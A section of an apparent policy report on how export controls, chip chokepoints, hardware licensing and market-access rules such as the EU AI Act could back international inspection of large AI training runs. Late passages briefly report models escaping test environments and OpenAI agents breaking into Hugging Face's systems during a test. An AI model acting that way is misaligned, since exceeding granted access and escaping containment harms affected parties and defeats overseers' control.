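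The next stage is lithography, in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Older "immersion" machines, sold by ASML and Japan's Nikon, use a longer wavelength, so a factory has to expose the same layer several times to print comparable detail. Lithography also requires photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on the silicon. Che Pan noted in *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China* that Japanese suppliers dominate the market for high-end photoresists.

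TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the processors for nearly all the leading AI chips from designers outside China. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of this memory, and the American company Micron made about a fifth of it in 2025. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC also does most of this packaging, and its limited packaging capacity held back Nvidia's output for much of 2023 and 2024.

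| Stage | Main suppliers | China's alternatives | American alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States | Huawei and Cambricon for chips; less advanced software | None needed |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Immersion machines | Machines already in American factories |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, at higher cost | Intel, and TSMC's plant in Arizona |
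| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Stockpiles and early domestic production | Micron |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Domestic packaging firms | Intel and Amkor |

Governments can restrict exports from factories on their territory, even those owned by foreign companies. Micron, an American company, makes most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan, whose governments could stop shipments.

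### American controls on China since 2022

The United States has used most of these chokepoints against China, though to preserve its own lead rather than to obtain inspections. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send China the fastest AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips. A year later the department restricted the H800 too, and Nvidia brought out the much slower H20.

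Controls on American exports alone would have left Chinese companies free to buy from Taiwan or South Korea. The United States therefore also claims authority, under its foreign direct product rule, over many goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Almost all advanced chip factories use these, so a Korean company may need Washington's permission to sell its memory chips to China. In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). It exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had introduced their own controls.

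The rules are hard to enforce. Processors that TSMC made for a Chinese design company later turned up in Huawei's AI chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put their number at more than two million. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave factories and packaging firms new procedures for checking their customers.

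Smugglers also buy finished chips through third countries. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated from open sources that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were comparable to H100s, they could carry out nearly five of our 10²⁶ FLOP runs at once. *5G CATS* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. It also describes the October 2026 arrest of a Californian server dealer, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of equipment to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In such cases, investigators worked out the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, the controls depend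 on someone being able to check where chips go after the sale, but provide no way to do it.

### Effects on Chinese computing power and models

Nobody knows how many chips China would have without the controls, so researchers have used other measures. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) compares the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy with the best one sold elsewhere, assuming perfect enforcement. The gap was almost 24-fold under the older rules and would shrink to about 3.5-fold under a proposed relaxation. These figures compare single chips, and a buyer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them.

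*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared whole installations. In its database of about 500 systems, the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in March 2025 and China had 15 per cent. The database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, and Chinese owners had good reasons not to publicise their machines. The American lead is probably real, but the controls cannot account for all of it, because American companies also spend much more.

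Chinese manufacturers have replaced some of the missing chips. SMIC, China's leading chip factory operator, has developed a process for making advanced chips using only immersion machines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) cites estimates that this process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips work. Huawei has been willing to pay the extra cost. Outsiders disagree about how many AI chips Huawei gets. SemiAnalysis, which gave the higher of the two estimates in the previous section, expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's output next. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

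Steinfeld (2025) argues that the controls encourage this investment and may push Chinese technology in directions the United States cannot influence. That is plausible, though China was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency before 2022. How much the objection matters depends on timing. If the most dangerous AI systems are a few years away, a delay in China's chip industry could cover the whole critical period. If they are decades away, the controls may help create a competitor that no longer needs foreign suppliers. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues for looser controls on similar grounds.

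The controls have not prevented Chinese companies from training good models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set of rules. The run was about a thirtieth the size of our example. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor on Huawei chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's.

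By November 2026, some of the latest Chinese models were performing on a par with ChatGPT and Claude, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*. US government tests in 2025 had found DeepSeek's models clearly behind. Even if the gap has closed, chips may still be a constraint, because developers can partly compensate for having fewer chips by improving their algorithms or training on a rival model's answers, and chip restrictions can do little to prevent either.

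The US government has also changed which chips it allows companies to sell to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could supply approved Chinese customers with the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory, if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case in January 2026 and capped the computing power of Nvidia's H200 shipments to China at half that of its H200 sales to American customers. This time the Chinese government hesitated because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Reuters reported in late January that China had approved the import of about 400,000 H200s by three large companies, but a month later Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from them.

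Four hundred thousand H200s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a week. The United States could have demanded substantial inspection rights in return for a delivery of that size, but it asked for a share of the revenue instead.

### Chips rented in third countries

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia does not have to import them. BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. It changed its position with an interim rule that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates to 15 November 2026. The rule took effect four days later.

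Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or one of 21 other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, somewhat less than DeepSeek needed for V3, and would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Renting small numbers of chips in many places would not necessarily avoid the limit, because the rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share a workload.

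The rule also applies to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner of an existing data centre needs permission before it starts providing restricted access. Data centres that already provide such access on a significant scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. If a data centre cannot or will not identify its customers, the exporter must assume that it provides restricted access. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

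Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their purpose, unless the recipient is American and the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

This is the closest any government has come to monitoring foreign data centres through the sale of chips, and a verification body would want much of the same information. Malaysia's trade minister has separately announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But the American rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The rule's effect on Chinese developers is not yet known because the 90 days have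 not run out.

### If China stays outside a US-led regime

If the United States founded a verification body and China refused to join, the coalition to deny China chips would largely exist already, because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have restricted sales. The closest thing this coalition has to an organisation is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. According to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*, the Netherlands attended the first summit without signing the declaration. It joined in June 2026.

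Ten Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. In it, they treat protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared task. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they plan working groups on topics including supply chains, security and AI adoption, but none on limiting or inspecting training runs. Taiwan did not sign. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA (2026) reported.

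A US-led verification body could use this coalition's controls as leverage by offering to lift them in stages as China admitted inspectors. This might appeal to China because its companies still want Nvidia's chips, even if its government would prefer that they didn't. The offer would lose value every year that Huawei's production grew. It would also give China no reason to open its data centres unless China believed the controls would end, and American officials have defended them since 2022 as a way of keeping China behind.

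Without China's cooperation, further chip restrictions could slow its developers but probably could not keep them below a compute threshold, since Huawei's Horinger campus alone could already exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. China also has a chokepoint in rare earths. It does about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth processing, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*, and has suspended its export controls on these metals only until 10 January 2027.

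### If the United States stays outside

At the end of 2026, the situation is closer to the reverse, in which European and Asian states would form a body without the United States. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all joined, they could in principle stop most of the growth in American computing power. Taiwan could withhold finished chips, South Korea memory, the Netherlands lithography machines, and Japan photoresists.

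A Taiwanese chip embargo would hurt American developers within months. A Dutch embargo on new machines might take years to reduce the supply of chips, because the machines already in factories would keep working, at least while ASML serviced them. Neither embargo would affect the chips already in American data centres. Suppose a developer's stock of chips would normally triple each year, and that better algorithms also let it do three times as much with each chip. Its effective computing power would then grow ninefold a year. A complete embargo would reduce this to threefold, or somewhat less if researchers needed extra chips to find the better algorithms. The developer would progress more slowly than planned but would still build more capable models than before, and its existing sites could still exceed the compute threshold.

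The four suppliers also depend on the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips to Nvidia's designs and could not sell them to someone else, and around three-quarters of its revenue comes from North America. ASML's EUV machines use light sources made by its subsidiary in San Diego. The US government could cut off design software, spare parts and American chipmaking equipment, and use the foreign direct product rule to forbid other companies from supplying replacements. Above all, the United States provides most of Taiwan's imported weapons, has tens of thousands of troops in Japan and South Korea, and leads the alliance that defends the Netherlands. A Taiwanese government that restricted chips to obtain inspections of American data centres would be risking its country's survival.

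The Dutch record is not encouraging either. In November 2022 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the United States could not simply impose its export policy because "the Americans need us too." Two months later, the Netherlands had reportedly agreed to tighten its controls on China. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which quotes her, drew on interviews with former senior officials from both countries and concluded that ASML by itself gives the Dutch little leverage.

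The United States is now trying to go further. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reported in December that Congress was adding the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill. The act would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's immersion machines in China. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it. If the Dutch government cannot stop the United States from controlling Dutch exports to China, it will have even more difficulty restricting exports to the United States itself.

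During the dispute over Greenland in January 2026, the Dutch think tank DenkWerk proposed limiting ASML's exports to put pressure on the United States, according to NL Times' *Block U.S. from EU markets, restrict ASML exports, Dutch think tank urges*. *How can the middle powers avoid getting...*, from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, suggests that allies should be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if the United States denies them its best AI. The essay concedes that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. Selling to China would also be a strange way to promote verification, because it would strengthen one uninspected country in order to punish another.

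*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would impose export controls on all non-members, followed by sanctions and eventually economic isolation if they carried on with dangerous AI research. Members would apply each penalty together so that the target could not retaliate against just one of them. The treaty would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. The four chip suppliers have only about 7 per cent of output and less than 3 per cent of population, so they could not bring it into effect alone. The European Union and India could probably meet both conditions without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, but they would then control ASML and not the supply of finished chips. A treaty that relies on chips for pressure should probably specify which suppliers must join before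 it takes effect.

Few supplier countries are free to choose one side. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Norwegian and Finnish Call and the San Francisco Declaration, and the Netherlands signed the Call and belongs to Pax Silica. Such governments are unlikely to support a full embargo on their main ally. They might agree to a smaller joint measure, such as making large buyers of memory or packaging report where their chips go. American companies could accept reporting more easily than foreign inspections, and the body would obtain some of the records it lacks.

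Restricting chips would put much more pressure on a non-member if the United States and China acted together. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the two countries, with export controls on chips and manufacturing inputs. They expect it to attract or restrain nearly everyone else, and they may well be right. But the coalition would first need the consent of the two states whose refusal is the problem here.

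### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

Nuclear exporters have tried for half a century to make inspection a condition of supply. In May 1974 India, which was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London the following year and agreed on common export rules, which they published in 1978. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty or inspectors, so members apply its guidelines through their own export laws. The group decides by consensus.

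At first, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines required inspection only of the exported items and what the buyer made with them. In 1992 the group asked its members to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear activities to IAEA inspection, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. India refused to open all of its activities.

The restrictions seriously damaged India's electricity programme. The government had planned 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000, although poor management and lack of money were also to blame. By 2008 a uranium shortage had left India's reactors running at about half their capacity. The weapons programme still continued, and India tested five more devices in 1998.

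By then, India was becoming a large market and a possible American partner against China. The Bush administration pressed for an exemption, and in September 2008 the group's 45 members agreed despite objections from Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. Inspectors gained access to more civilian reactors. India also confirmed its moratorium on tests and brought its export rules into line with the group's.

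In exchange, the suppliers gave up most of their remaining leverage without getting inspectors into the weapons programme. India could then fuel its civilian reactors with foreign uranium and keep more of its own for bombs. The exemption also weakened the rule for other countries. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, which had no exemption, and argued that an older contract covered them.

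India was a fairly poor country when the group began, and all the main suppliers were on the other side, yet after 34 years they had obtained only partial inspection. The group exempted India once it had become valuable enough that its strongest opponent preferred its friendship. The United States is already that valuable to every state that could deny it chips. Restricting uranium also exerts more pressure than restricting chips, because a reactor needs fresh fuel regularly, whereas a data centre can use the same chips for years.

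### Chips that need permission to run

Engineers could build chips that stop working without regular approval, so that an embargo would also affect chips a country already had. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that the security processor beside each chip should enforce rules as well as keep records. In one version, the chip would need a digital operating licence, which members could decline to renew if the owner's government stopped cooperating.

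Owners with more chips would have to be given shorter licences. With 90-day licences, an owner of 29,000 chips who was refused a renewal could not quite finish our 100-day run, but the owner of a site like Colossus 2 could complete more than twenty such runs.

Governments may refuse to buy chips that a foreign power can switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back door. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a source reporting that a committee of the House of Representatives passed the Chip Security Act, a bill to require such tracking, in March 2026. Each such step makes Huawei's chips more attractive to Chinese buyers, even if they are slower.

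Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the security processor together, or each supply their own and have the chip lock if the two processors disagreed. They think using two processors might raise the extra cost from perhaps 5 per cent to 10 per cent. They also acknowledge that the millions of existing chips without such processors would have to be managed separately.

Conditional chips work only on a country that has to buy from members. American companies design the leading chips, so Taiwan could not add a licensing system to Nvidia's products without Nvidia's help. The United States could therefore impose conditional chips on China or the Gulf states, but a coalition without the United States could not easily impose them on American developers.

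Such pressure could also affect the verification body's reputation. Suppliers gain commercially or militarily when a rival loses access to chips, so the rival will distrust any finding of non-compliance that they helped make. The nuclear system separates inspections, which the IAEA carries out, from decisions about what to sell, which suppliers make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar division between an international AI agency, which would set standards and monitor compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement, under which supplier states could withhold chips from countries that shelter unregulated developers.

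That separation would achieve little if the suppliers could ignore the inspectors' findings, good or bad. The agreement should therefore state in advance which findings stop deliveries and which require the suppliers to resume them, so that a country that admits inspectors can count on getting its chips.

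## Making market access depend on inspection

Governments that have no chips to withhold may still have customers that a leading developer wants. Under a market access rule, members of a verification body admit a product only if its maker, or the maker's home state, has passed inspection. A developer can still refuse to open its records, but it then loses sales in member countries. Members do not need the home state's consent, because they apply the rule on their own territory, where international law gives them wide freedom to regulate foreign sellers.

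The United States already makes access to its drug market depend on inspection. Before the pandemic, the Food and Drug Administration inspected foreign drug factories roughly a thousand times a year, although it has no legal authority there. Since 2012, American law has barred drugs from any factory that delays, limits or refuses an inspection. Indian and Chinese manufacturers normally let the inspectors in because they want American customers. A factory's home government can still obstruct inspections, as China did when it held up visas for additional inspectors until Vice President Biden raised the matter in Beijing in December 2013.

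### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed certifying whole countries, whereas drug inspectors judge each factory separately. Under this system, called jurisdictional certification, states would set up an International AI Organization to work out minimum standards with national regulators, and each government would write those standards into its own law. The law might require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the company that trains it and for any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would certify a country once its auditors had confirmed that the government had passed the required laws and could reliably enforce them.

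Certified countries would close their markets to products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. Optionally, a country would have to apply these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of sanctions, but under this rule a government that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk its own exports. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of one key market could set off a cascade of departures, leaving a weaker agreement or none. A coalition formed without the United States would have this problem from the start, because every member would have to choose between American AI and its own certificate.

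National regulators, rather than the organisation's auditors, would normally inspect a company's data centres, which keeps trade secrets inside the country. Small states could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them. This might suit a home state that fears espionage, but other members would have to trust its government to be strict with its own most valuable companies. Trager and colleagues mention that importing countries could also insist on monitoring foreign companies directly, but they expect this to be controversial and think it could make certification less attractive.

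Trager and colleagues use as models the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, which all audit governments and leave the penalties to other governments. The money-laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, found that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether criminals launder less money as a result. An AI certificate could have the same weakness if auditors mostly read laws and visited ministries. The sensors and cryptographic records described earlier could give the auditors better evidence.

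The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* applies a similar condition to chip imports. Customs officers can check a shipment of chips more easily than they can check where an online service comes from, but an import condition puts no pressure on a country that designs the chips itself.

Certifying countries has another drawback when most of the leading developers are in one country. If the United States refused to take part, members would have to exclude every American company, including any that had offered to admit inspectors, and customers in member countries would lose most of the best models at once. If members certified companies instead, customers could switch from a developer that refused inspection to one that accepted it, which would make the threat of exclusion more believable.

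### Ozone, chemical weapons and ships

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a successful trade restriction in a treaty. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals that damage the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members by 1990 and exporting to them by 1993. In 1993 they also closed their markets to non-members' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other listed products that contained the chemicals. The treaty could take effect only once it had at least 11 members with two-thirds of world consumption, so outsiders would have at most a third of the market to trade in. A non-member that kept to the limits and supplied the data to prove it could ask for the same treatment as a member.

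The most important outsiders were developing economies. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, although both had planned to use more CFCs as more people bought refrigerators. South Korea, which sold cars and appliances to members, also joined in 1992. Members had also set up a fund to help poorer countries change their factories, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Nobody can separate the effect of the money from that of the trade ban. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and Taiwan, which could not join, adopted the limits anyway.

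The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, supported the Montreal Protocol from the start, so members controlled the market, substitutes and money that outsiders needed. A coalition of European and Asian states would offer an American AI developer customers, but no better technology and little money that the developer could not raise elsewhere.

In 1993 the Protocol's members concluded that they could not practically ban trade in products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards that factories had cleaned with the chemicals. A medicine or car designed with an uninspected model would be just as hard to identify. The proposal by Trager and colleagues to exclude goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI would face this problem, but a ban on selling access to the model itself would not.

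The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 put trade pressure on a much stronger outsider, the United States. It prohibits chemical weapons and opens parts of the civilian chemical industry to inspection. Three years after it took effect, members would have to stop trading with non-members in a group of chemicals that have both military and commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas. The United States had signed the Convention but not ratified it, and the American chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost as much as $600 million a year in exports. That was about 1 per cent of the industry's roughly $60 billion in exports, but it gave a large industry a reason to lobby for an arms-control treaty. The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

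The threat of lost trade worked in favourable conditions. American negotiators had helped to write the Convention, the United States had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, and President Clinton wanted to ratify. The threat helped him persuade hesitant senators, which is easier than persuading a president who opposes inspection. Outside the Convention, the United States would also have had no seat on the governing council, and Americans could not have served as inspectors. In return, the senators attached 28 conditions to their resolution, including one that forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the United States. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

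Egypt and North Korea have not joined despite the same restrictions, and Israel has signed but never ratified. For these governments, the trade at stake matters less than the military reasons for staying out. A government that sees advanced AI as the basis of its military power might also stay out, even if its companies would prefer that it join.

Port inspections apply treaty rules to ships from countries that have not joined the treaties. A ship is mainly the responsibility of the state whose flag it flies, but it cannot earn money without visiting other countries' ports. Under the main conventions on safety and pollution, members must give ships from non-members "no more favourable treatment" than their own. Port officials examine the ship, its papers and its crew, and can detain it until the owner repairs serious faults. The European countries and Canada, which have coordinated these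 inspections since 1982, carry out around 17,000 a year and detain about one ship in 25.

Few of those ships come from non-members, since the main safety convention covers about 99 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. The Maritime Labour Convention, which took effect in 2013, is a better test because the United States has not ratified it. The US Coast Guard still set up a voluntary inspection scheme so that American ships could prove they met the treaty's standards and avoid delays in foreign ports. But the United States had little at stake, since fewer than 200 large merchant ships fly its flag and rules on sailors' cabins and working hours do not threaten national security.

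A ship entering port brings its engines, logbooks and crew to the inspector, but a customer in Rotterdam can use an AI model while the model, the training records and the chips all remain in Texas. Port inspection would be a close precedent only if the developer had to send evidence about the training run along with the product.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the closest existing example. The European Commission applies its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to any company that places such a model on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere. Companies face further duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a tenth of the run in our example, and our 29,000 chips would complete it in ten days. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was below the threshold.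 A company can argue that its model is safe despite its size. The Commission can also add smaller models or change the threshold, which makes the threshold much easier to adjust than one in a treaty.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers must also document how much computation they used and how long training took, and give the Commission's AI Office these figures on request. The AI Act therefore entitles European officials to the figure they would need to apply a compute threshold, even for a training run in the United States.

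EU regulators have much less ability to confirm what developers report. The Commission can test a model through a remote connection and ask for its source code, but the rules for models give it no right to enter a data centre. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the AI Office can inspect a provider's premises when it investigates certain AI systems, the products that companies build around models. Outside the EU, its officials would still need the host state's consent. In November, several civil society groups asked European leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computation and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An obvious way to start would be to use outside observers' chip counts and power estimates.

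The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model for testing, require the developer to reduce risks and impose fines. It can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

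The European Commission has limited power to block market access. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it "may request" a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Act allows a fine if the provider refuses. A developer willing to pay the fine might therefore keep selling its model while it disputed the request, whereas a ship detained by port officials could not keep operating during a dispute.

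The EU is stricter about some other products. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover. The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) that the Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta on the day the ban began to ask how they were keeping such apps off their services. Members of a verification body could likewise ask app stores and cloud companies to stop offering an uninspected model. Most of the large ones are American, so the US government might press them to refuse.

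The European Commission has started cautiously with the most advanced models. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some questions concerned safety, security and outside testing, while others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

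Lawyers describe the legal force of these requests differently. Mondaq calls them binding and says that a company could face the full 3 per cent fine for ignoring one. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may decline a simple request but must not give a misleading answer, and Mondaq itself describes simple requests about AI systems this way. Before August, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that information requests and model access would become mandatory that month, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The developers of the most advanced models answered, so the Commission has not had to settle the point with them.

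On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which cases affected Europe. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, even an honest answer to a binding request would be incomplete. Uuk reported that the Commission also asked whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

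By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly announced a fine or a forced withdrawal of a general-purpose model under the Act. Enforcement had begun only four months earlier, which is a short time for a European investigation, and Virkkunen has said that formal investigations are possible. The small staff may be a more lasting problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the research group Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

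### Fines and lost sales

The Act's fines are large by European standards, but exclusion from the EU market would cost a developer much more. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion a year, 20 per cent of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.5 billion. Exclusion would cost it $10 billion in sales a year, so its losses would exceed the fine after about 55 days. The table shows how this changes with the size of the market.

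| Share of the developer's sales in the market | Sales lost in a year | Time until lost sales equal a $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $0.5 billion | 3 years |
| 5 per cent | $2.5 billion | about 7 months |
| 20 per cent | $10 billion | 55 days |
| 40 per cent | $20 billion | 27 days |

Lost sales overstate the damage, because the developer would no longer have to pay for the chips and electricity that serve those customers. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, exclusion from the EU would cost it $4 billion a year, still more than twice the fine. The developer would weigh that loss against the drawbacks of inspection, including any delay and the risk of leaked secrets. If it thought that keeping inspectors out was worth $2 billion a year, it would pay a single fine of $1.5 billion but would probably accept inspection to avoid exclusion. A country that accounts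 for 1 per cent of the developer's sales could not change the developer's decision with either penalty, so small members would have to apply the rule together.

Italy has tried excluding two developers for breaches of privacy law. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI gave users more information and control over their data. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek, which had claimed that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the model's parameters and run them. Control over market access gives members little leverage over a developer that gives its models away and earns little in their countries.

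Exclusion also hurts the members' own hospitals, companies and researchers, who would have to use weaker models while competitors elsewhere used the best ones. The developer knows this and may wait for them to complain. Members could reduce the damage by exempting security research or giving existing customers time to switch, though each concession reduces the pressure on the developer to accept inspection.

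A threat to stop buying AI models is weak if the developer's home government is prepared to withhold them first. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic block foreign nationals from its Claude Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction after the company addressed its concerns, but White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* describes how the episode alarmed members of the European Parliament about Europe's dependence on foreign AI.

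### Models that nobody sells

An access rule takes effect when a developer offers a product for sale. If a company uses a model only for its own work, such as writing software or designing the next model, members have no sale to forbid. The AI Act does not normally cover a model that its developer uses only internally. It also exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, and Trager and colleagues leave such systems to separate agreements. A state project could therefore train the most capable model in the world without needing foreign customers.

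A model intended for sale may do harm before it reaches the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Requiring inspectors to approve those models before members admitted them to their markets would not have prevented the break-in. A ban on sales also does not prevent a thief from copying a model's parameters or protect members from an attack that uses the model.

Members could apply pressure earlier by admitting a model only if its developer had notified the verification body before the run began, saved the signed records and kept the chips available for inspection. A developer that expected to sell in Europe in a year would then have a reason to cooperate from the first day of training. The AI Act already does a little of this by requiring a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it is developing one of the most advanced models.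 In two weeks, our 29,000 chips could complete 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

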